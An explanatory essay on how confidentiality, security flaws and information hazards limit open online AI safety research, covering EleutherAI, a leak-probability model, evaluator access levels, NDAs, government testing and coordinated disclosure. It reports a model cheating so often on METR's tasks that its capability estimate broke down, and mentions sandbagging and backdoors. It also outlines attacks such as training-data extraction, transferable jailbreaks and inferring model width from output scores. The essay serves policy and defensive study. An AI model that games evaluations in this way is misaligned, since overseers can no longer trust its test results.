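# Confidentiality, trust and hazardous information as limits on open online AI safety research

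## What open online research is, and what cannot be shared in it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A large part of the field, alignment research, is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Companies, universities and government institutes do much of this research, but groups that meet only on the internet do some of it. Open online research is the work such groups do in public, where outsiders can join and anyone can read the drafts, code and results.

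Some safety questions suit open online research. Others depend on material withheld from the public, such as a company's unreleased model, an unfixed software flaw, or knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm.

### How an open project runs

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a group-chat platform, where volunteers set out to build a public counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how the group's projects develop. A member raises a question, often after reading a new paper, and usually runs the first experiments alone. Others who are interested join as volunteers, and once the plan is clear, the group can ask for time on EleutherAI's shared computers. The project may also get its own channel, which everyone on the server can read, so visitors can follow the work and sometimes help with a problem.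 When the project ends, its members announce the result to the whole server. Almost all of this happens in writing, which leaves a searchable log for newcomers.

A project from EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, a five-week online programme for people with little research experience, illustrates the scale of this work. The 2026 plan called for three to ten participants, each giving six hours a week, to test whether reasoning models sometimes reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Participants write each problem in three versions, one clean, one with a subtle hint and one with a misleading hint. They run open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on all three, then compare the answers, the written reasoning and the activations (the numbers a network computes while producing its output). They publish the problems, code, labelled responses and a report online.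 No step requires confidential information, so anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the project.

The clearest gain is that more people can take part. For the first run of the programme, in August 2025, EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people, and 99 were still active at the end. The event had no budget. At least four workshop papers followed, but only one of the four, on reducing false statements by language models, has much to do with safety. The others are about piano music, audio compression and spatial vision. Programmes devoted to safety operate in a similar way. AI Safety Camp ran teams online for three months from January 2026, and SPAR, which matches mentors with remote participants, listed 137 projects for spring 2026.

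Contributors also don't need to live near a laboratory. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month and participation from more than 30 countries. Outside criticism is harder to measure. Phang and colleagues report that public discussion drew in researchers who faced the same problems elsewhere, and that members shared negative results and half-tested conjectures that papers tend to omit. They were describing their own community and had no closed group for comparison, but open discussion could plausibly bring in criticism this way. Some projects also exist purely to check earlier work. One of the 2026 projects aims to find out why two studies of the same interpretability tool disagree.

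Volunteers also leave, and Scotti warns in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that a project can spend its time training people who then disappear. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and now has 15 staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers, though there is little distinction between them on its server. Other groups that people call open are less open than EleutherAI. According to Phang and colleagues, in 2022 BigScience used an invitation-only workspace, and LAION did a substantial amount of its research on a private server, although it also had a public one.

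### Three kinds of restricted material

Confidential material is information whose owner limits who may see it. For an AI company this includes a model's architecture, training data, weights (learned parameters) and the computers that run it, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which followed workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. A security-sensitive finding is a flaw that helps attackers until someone fixes it. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2011 for the risk itself, according to LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, but people now commonly use it for the information.

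The distinction matters because the three restrictions end in different ways.

| Kind of material | Who can lift the restriction? | Does it expire? | Can anyone undo a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The owner | Only when the owner publishes or a contract runs out | In part: the owner can close access and demand that sites remove copies |
| Security-sensitive | Usually the finder and whoever maintains the affected system, by agreement | Normally yes, once users have installed a fix | No, but a fix removes most of the harm |
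| Hazardous | Nobody has clear authority, and each person who knows it can publish | There is no set date; it may fade if defences improve or the knowledge becomes common anyway | No |

Confidential material can be withdrawn only to a limited extent once it has leaked. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Within hours users had copied the code across GitHub, a site for sharing software (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*). The leak led to some 8,100 takedown notices under US copyright law (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). A notice can remove a public copy, but not a private download or what a competitor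 has already learned by reading the code. Still, Anthropic had a legal claim to the code, while a hazardous fact often has no owner who could make one.

One result can fall under all three headings. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The models were confidential. The weaknesses were security-sensitive because systems in use still depended on the affected mathematics, and the methods were plausibly hazardous because they might help someone find further attacks. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

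These restrictions may end at different times. Releasing the models would end their confidentiality but leave the flaws as dangerous as before. The remedy for the flaws is to move to newer cryptographic standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but everyone else has to move too. The methods could stay dangerous even longer if they work on other schemes.

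How much secrecy a result needs depends on more than its subject. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other AI-assisted attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other applied to a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in production, so the details were of little use to attackers, and publishing them let other cryptographers check them.

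### Why open groups keep secrets badly

An open group does not know who its members are. EleutherAI has no formal membership, so anyone who claims to be a member is one. A commenter on the post *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects* said EleutherAI's server had over 22,000 members, roughly a hundred times the number EleutherAI counts as active in a month. The two figures may come from different years, but most members clearly don't post, and they may not read the messages either. Even a full list of members would miss some readers, since Discord lets people view messages on many public servers without joining.

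Public online messages are easy to copy, and the copies last. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting 2.05 billion messages, some dating back to 2015, from 3,167 public Discord servers in a little over two weeks. The researchers replaced usernames with pseudonyms before releasing the data, but another collector might not. Deleting the original message changes little once a copy like this exists.

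Open groups also have only weak sanctions. A company can dismiss an employee or sue over a broken non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids passing on specified information. An open group can ban an account, but its owner can return under another name. Phang and colleagues describe how outsiders could publish EleutherAI's ideas without credit. The group's remedies included citing its own tweets and writing up findings on its blog, but these did not always work. On hazardous material, Phang and colleagues acknowledge that EleutherAI reviews its major releases but "cannot apply similar scrutiny to all discussion", so it relies on community norms.

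A group can't remove these features without losing much of what makes it useful. Newcomers can use the log to catch up in an afternoon, even though it also preserves careless messages. Open access brings in critics the group doesn't know, along with unknown readers.

### A simple model of leaks

A short formula shows how quickly numbers work against secrecy. Suppose *n* people hold a secret, and each of them, independently of the others, has probability *p* of leaking it during a project, whether on purpose or by accident. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

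1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 6% for a group of six people and about 95% for a group of 300. It passes 50% at 69 people. A group that wants to keep it below 5% can have at most five people.

These figures are illustrative because the 1% is assumed, not measured. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a similar model and estimates *p* from three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. At the upper value, 300 people would have roughly a 7% chance of a leak in a year, rather than 95%. Grimes meant these values as lower bounds, though. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret, which lowers the estimate because many of them probably knew nothing. His cases also involve paid staff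 in government bodies, so they are a poor guide to volunteers who have signed nothing.

*p* also differs from person to person, and vetting (checking who someone is and whether they can be trusted before giving them access) aims to lower it. If vetting cut *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of exposure for 300 people would fall from 95% to 26%. Missing one high-risk person greatly raises the chance, since five people at 1% and a sixth at 20% have a combined chance of 24%. People who leave the project still know the secret, so *n* has to include everyone who has ever seen it. Grimes's first version of the model allowed the chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one in which the chance only rises with time.

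The formula's weakest assumption is that leaks are independent of each other. Anthropic at first gave Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find security flaws, to only about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord chat gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was located partly from information that hackers had earlier taken from another company, Mercor, so one leak made the next easier. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Even if 3,000 people were careful enough that each had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, the formula gives a 95% chance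 of at least one leak.

Shared causes can also make the formula too pessimistic. The Claude Code leak came from a packaging mistake in a single release, and the chance of such a mistake depends more on the release process than on how many employees know the code. Suppose 300 people keep a secret on one server, and it can leak only if someone misconfigures the server, which has a 1% chance of happening. The total risk is then 1%, whatever *n* is. A real project has both shared and individual risks, so the formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting a leak. An open server does badly in any such comparison because its organisers can't estimate *n*, let alone *p*.

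Any piece of safety research therefore raises two separate questions: whether it must be closed and, if so, whether it must be done in one place. Six vetted people in six cities can share a file that no outsider may open, and a team in a single room can publish everything it does. People often merge the two questions, perhaps because they picture secret work happening in a guarded office. Closing the work limits *n*. Bringing it into one building helps only so far as it lowers *p* or removes a shared weakness, for example by making files harder to copy, and it excludes everyone who can't move there.

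## Unreleased models and what outside researchers may see

An unreleased model is one that a company uses or tests internally but hasn't made available to the public. Most safety researchers can't study these models, but developers give early access to external evaluators, people or organisations outside the company who test its models. Much of their work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer decides how much an evaluator sees and usually has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

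### What a developer protects

Weights are the most sensitive part of a model to share, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

A competitor can sometimes copy a model without its files through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of prompts and training a second model on the answers. This requires only ordinary query access. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. A model's raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the unedited text it writes while working towards an answer. This text would probably make better training material than the answers alone,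 and developers often show the public only a summary of it.

Outside researchers who can see a language model's raw output scores can work out part of its architecture. Before the model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *h* is 8,000. Each query then yields 100,000 scores, but all the score lists lie in a space of at most 8,000 dimensions. Someone who collects more than 8,000 lists can find *h*, the width of the model, by counting the independent directions among them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of reverse engineering among the main risks of giving evaluators more than plain query access.

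An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass on what they learned at one, such as its training methods, to another, as Charnock and colleagues point out. An invitation to test a model can also reveal release plans before any testing starts, since it suggests that a launch is near. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release. That date comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, who used an AI model to collect published access times and spot-checked the results.

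### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators had no common vocabulary for access, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query a model and read its output. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see or adjust some of the model's internals, and with white-box access they can examine and change any part of it. Each level also specifies what the developer discloses about the model and how long the evaluator has.

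| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model and read its chain of thought; try versions from earlier in training and a version without safety training; switch the safety filters off | System prompt and available tools; which dangerous topics the training data includes or leaves out; brief statements about internal tests; how the safety filters work and perform | At least 20 business days |
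| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, and fine-tune the model on any data, change how it selects tokens, and see token probabilities and filter responses | All of AL1, and detailed test methods, sampling settings and non-public tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, and read and change activations, see gradients (the signals that guide training), fine-tune towards any objective and inspect the filters directly | All of AL2, and the detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

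AL1 mostly helps with testing errors that safeguards cause. A public model may fail to explain a cyberattack because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse, and someone testing only the public version may not be able to tell which. Testing a "helpful-only" version, without the refusal training, settles many of these cases. The chain of thought helps with others, for instance by showing that the model could have given the answer but withheld it. Both reduce false negatives, where tests miss a dangerous capability. AL1 still leaves many gaps, because no set of prompts can cover everything a user might type, and black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). It also carries some risk of distillation, and a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a real attack.

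At AL2 the evaluator can measure rare behaviour more precisely. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-token answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about a million tries to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%, because a million tries produce about 100 hits and the relative error is about 1/√100. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can read the rate from a single query. Longer answers are harder to measure this way because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, and a short round of this extra training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, which gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model. By granting this access, the developer exposes architectural details and any weaknesses the evaluator finds in the filters.

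AL3 probably gives the most accurate results. An evaluator can look inside the network for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or alter its internal state to provoke behaviour that no prompt has produced. The same access could let a dishonest evaluator recover some or all of the parameters. However, the evidence for the benefits comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

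They link the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code has three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could judge current practice only from public information. Their labels omit some detail. For example, they describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, because the Code expects evaluators to check whether those filters work.

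### How long evaluators get

Under the Code, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most evaluations, but published access times are usually much shorter. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that external evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week. According to dates collected by miclchen, AISI received an early version on Monday 22 September 2025 and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. Both descriptions are understandable, since that is one calendar week but only five working days. The evaluators' access time fell well short of even AL1, whatever else they could see.

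Outside evaluators got no more time with later models. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR got access to GPT-5 20 business days before release, though it may not have kept that access until the launch, and its evaluation took three weeks. These figures may not be typical, because many developers don't publish how long evaluators had.

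An evaluator can run existing tests in a week, but designing a new test, or repeating one that failed for technical reasons, usually takes longer. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Extra time also reduces false positives, where a test overstates the danger, because evaluators can rerun tests that gave surprising results and look for mistakes.

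Developers have reasons to keep the testing period short. Staff have to supervise the work, the launch may have to wait, and a model can change so much in a month that evaluators test something different from what the public gets. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer queries to get a usable estimate. More documents help less, because an evaluator with five days may not have time to read them.

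### The RUSI taskforce and its risk matrix

A defence think tank in London, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), convened a taskforce to work out what could go wrong when developers let evaluators in. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote its report of May 2026, sort the threats into seven categories:

- Model theft: an adversary obtains a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation.
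- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by poisoning its data or inserting a backdoor, so that every later user gets the altered version.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards with crafted inputs and leaves the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through human or technical error.
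- Credential compromise: an adversary steals an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

The taskforce treated weaponisation, the use of a model's capabilities for real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven threats. It then rated each kind of access against each threat. A high rating means the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably, and a low rating means it contributes little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination the taskforce considered not applicable.

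| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
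| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The table is useful mainly because it separates kinds of access that people often treat as one. Evaluation results, for example, don't directly help anyone copy a model, but an attacker could use leaked results to find weak defences. Permission to change a model's internals has four high ratings, more than any other row. Even simple queries carry some risk, so a developer can't make access safe by limiting everyone to AL1.

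These ratings are expert opinion. The taskforce held three virtual workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts before peer review. Google, which supported the project, sells closed models and might benefit from strict rules on access. But the report argues for more outside evaluation, so it isn't clear how Google's support might have influenced it, if at all. Hurel and colleagues say that "some of the threats are hypothetical" and that the ratings are indicative.

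Most of the taskforce's examples also don't involve evaluators. Its example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that someone made by fine-tuning an open model, which required no special access. Its example of credential compromise is the theft of login tokens from a sales chatbot. The closest case is LLaMA, which leaked after a release to approved researchers. The ratings also don't measure how often an attack happens, so they can't supply the probability *p* in the leak formula. A developer could still use them to decide which precautions to take first, and the taskforce pairs each category with recommended controls, such as logins that expire automatically.

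Hurel and colleagues conclude that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but in their matrix each has a high rating, while configuration has no high ratings. They also list stolen credentials as a risk of access to tools and connected systems, but mark that combination as not applicable in the matrix. These small inconsistencies matter if a developer wants to use the ratings to refuse a request.

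A bigger disagreement concerns fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they think developers could offer today without significant security risk. The taskforce also places fine-tuning in AL2 but rates it together with direct changes to the weights, in the row with the most high ratings. The risk depends largely on the setup. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's own servers, they can't alter the model customers use, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards. Charnock and colleagues seem closer to right in that case, although the tuned copy could still help someone do harm while it exists.

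The taskforce borrowed the names AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but defined them differently. Raw chain of thought and system prompts belong to AL1 in the original scheme and to AL2 in the taskforce's version. A contract that promises "AL1 access" would therefore need to list what it includes.

### What evaluators may publish

Access to an unreleased model normally comes with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), whose wording affects what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may publish non-commercial research with OpenAI's written approval, but they may include confidential information only if OpenAI expressly permits it. Confidential information includes non-public models, their outputs and anything the assessor produces by using them. It also includes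 the terms of the contract, so these clauses are public only because OpenAI published them.

Whether a model counts as non-public depends on the proposed date of publication, so many results stop being confidential once the model launches. But the definition covers each version and snapshot separately, and a developer would not normally release a version without safeguards. Results from such a version stay confidential after the launch unless OpenAI approves them, and these results are often the most informative about what the model can do. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which have no fixed limit. Two years is a long time in this field. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and its first GPT-6 models about thirteen months later.

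For its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under what it calls a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In return, METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without guardrails, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks and described incidents from its internal use of the model.

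The private information affected METR's conclusions. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information.

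There is a reasonable case for this kind of review, because an evaluator may not recognise a trade secret and could reveal it to every competitor in one sentence. A developer that can check the text first will probably share more. METR calls such review "very reasonable" and describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response, and it can publish anything based only on information that is now public.

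The objection is that readers have to take this on trust. They can't tell whether a developer has softened a report, and they may never hear of one that it blocked. METR warns that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is broader than METR's informal understanding, and a dispute over accuracy can easily become one over judgement. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the result. But even an unpaid evaluator will usually want access to the next model, and so has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the developer over the current one.

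The objection seems right about what such a report can prove, but it isn't a good reason to abandon review. A contract could let the developer remove secrets, forbid it to change or block conclusions, and require the evaluator to mark every removal. METR's arrangement came fairly close to this in practice. But it depended on goodwill, which an alarming finding would test far more than METR's mostly reassuring one did.

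NDAs also exclude open groups, since nobody can sign for a public server's unknown readers. A member could sign individually, but couldn't then discuss the work in the group's channels. Open researchers therefore have to rely on the published report or wait for the launch and test the public version themselves.

### Government access before release

Governments have also negotiated access. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements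 allow testing in classified environments. This access helps officials, but open researchers are unlikely to see much of the results.

In an order, President Trump has since asked companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In August the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how the government would report the results. The White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

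Britain's AISI also depends on cooperation, since it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's account as cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended it on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

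The restriction lasted 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Although AISI is a well-funded government body with security arrangements that few private evaluators could match, it nearly lost its access for reasons that had little to do with trust in its ability to keep secrets.

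The US centre has also had trouble over its independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Private auditors may soon have a larger role. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a voluntary agreement of 30 September in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If those auditors sign contracts like the ones OpenAI has published, they will still need a developer's approval to share much of what they find.

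## Security findings and the period of secrecy before a fix

A researcher who has signed no contract may still need to keep a finding secret for a while. Anyone with an ordinary account might find a way past a model's safeguards, and posting it immediately would help attackers before the developer could respond. Software security handles such cases through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw, keeps it from everyone else for an agreed period (the embargo), and then publishes it.

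### A 90-day deadline in practice

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for the software), with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainer confirms the flaw and works out whom it affects. The two sides agree on an embargo, during which the maintainer writes and tests a fix. The finder publishes the details after the fix is released, ideally once most users have installed it.

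Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave the flaw unfixed and expect the finder to stay silent indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the usual limit. If the maintainer releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so users can update. If the maintainer misses the deadline, the team normally publishes anyway.

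Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) applied a 90-day disclosure deadline to a flaw in an AI model in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They had found that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT repeat passages memorised from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of queries.

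| Date | What the researchers did | What an open discussion thread would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Discovered the flaw | A working attack that anyone with an account could copy |
| 12 July to 29 August | Had not yet told OpenAI | Which versions of the prompt worked best and what kind of private data came out |
| 30 August | Reported the flaw to OpenAI, which started the 90 days | That the attack probably still worked, since OpenAI had only just received the report |
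| 31 August to 27 November | Kept the method private | Any change in ChatGPT's defences, and members' attempts to get past it |
| 28 November | Published the paper | Little that readers of the paper couldn't also learn |

An open thread would have given attackers the method 140 days before publication. OpenAI could also have read the thread and might have responded sooner. But an attacker would only have had to copy a prompt, while OpenAI had to change a product that millions of people were using.

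A group can still say publicly that an embargo exists. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. However, InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn even small public hints about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less effective and fast fixes more important.

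### Why AI flaws fit the routine badly

A programmer can usually fix a software bug by rewriting particular lines of code, but the ChatGPT flaw could not be traced to any. OpenAI could block the prompt with a filter, but the model would still have memorised the text, and a different prompt might bring it out. Nasr and colleagues distinguished between patching one attack and fixing the underlying weakness. For many AI flaws only a patch is available, so an embargo that lasts until there is a full fix might never end. A set deadline avoids this, but the finder may then publish details of a weakness that still exists.

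A reported attack is also harder to confirm, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, a developer who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no success and might reject the report. The developer would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A useful report therefore states the exact model version, the settings and how often the attack worked.

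One flaw can affect several companies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models and found that some also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More people learn the secret with each company the finder warns, and the slowest company to respond can delay publication. Developers of open-weight models can release a safer version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

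Researchers told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws, in June 2017. The flaws stayed under embargo for about seven months, until public code changes led outsiders to guess what was wrong. Those researchers knew whom to tell, but someone who finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice may not. If one company built the chatbot on another company's model, the fault could lie with either of them. Their security teams may also decide that a harmful answer is outside their remit because nobody has broken into a system.

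### Safe harbour and flaw reports

People who find flaws need some assurance that reporting them won't get them into trouble. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the major developers' terms of service prohibited much of what safety testing requires, such as trying to get past safeguards. Testers risked losing their accounts and, in principle, being sued. The paper proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. To support this second promise, the company could let universities or non-profits decide who qualified, or offer an independent appeal.

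The second promise is probably worth more to a volunteer, since companies can close accounts automatically and lawsuits are rare. It is also harder to keep, because a tester and a criminal can type the same prompts, and someone has to tell them apart, either before the work begins or on appeal. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the research touches.

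*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, covered what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposed a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, so that companies could reproduce and rank reports more quickly. It asked developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, not only traditional security bugs, and to protect the people who report them. It also called for shared infrastructure to send each report to every company and institution it might affect. This infrastructure would help most with flaws that several models share, but a central store of unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for thieves.

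Developers have adopted parts of this, mostly through bounties. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a comparable jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but testers had to apply and sign an NDA covering their prompts and findings. These schemes pay for work that might once have led to an account ban, but they give testers less freedom than a safe harbour would, because the company chooses who takes part and, under an NDA, whether anyone else learns the result. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to the 2024 proposal. Its signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy.

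### The Linux distributors' private lists

Most of these arrangements put a company in charge, but an older one for Linux, a free operating system, does not. Many separate organisations, such as Debian and Red Hat, package Linux into versions called distributions. A single flaw often affects most distributions, so these organisations need to prepare fixes at the same time without alerting attackers. They do this by email on private lists, chiefly linux-distros, which the security project Openwall runs. Members are often in different countries and don't need to meet.

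Openwall's founder, known as Solar Designer (2017), set out criteria for joining the lists and asked for comments on them in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*. A distribution must be an actively maintained Unix-like system with a public record of fixing security flaws promptly. Outsiders can't read what is shared on the private lists, but each distribution applies in its own thread on oss-security, a public list where anyone can read the application and object. Openwall (2017) also gave existing members the task of vouching for new people, provided they are confident that the newcomer is trustworthy and will use the list properly.

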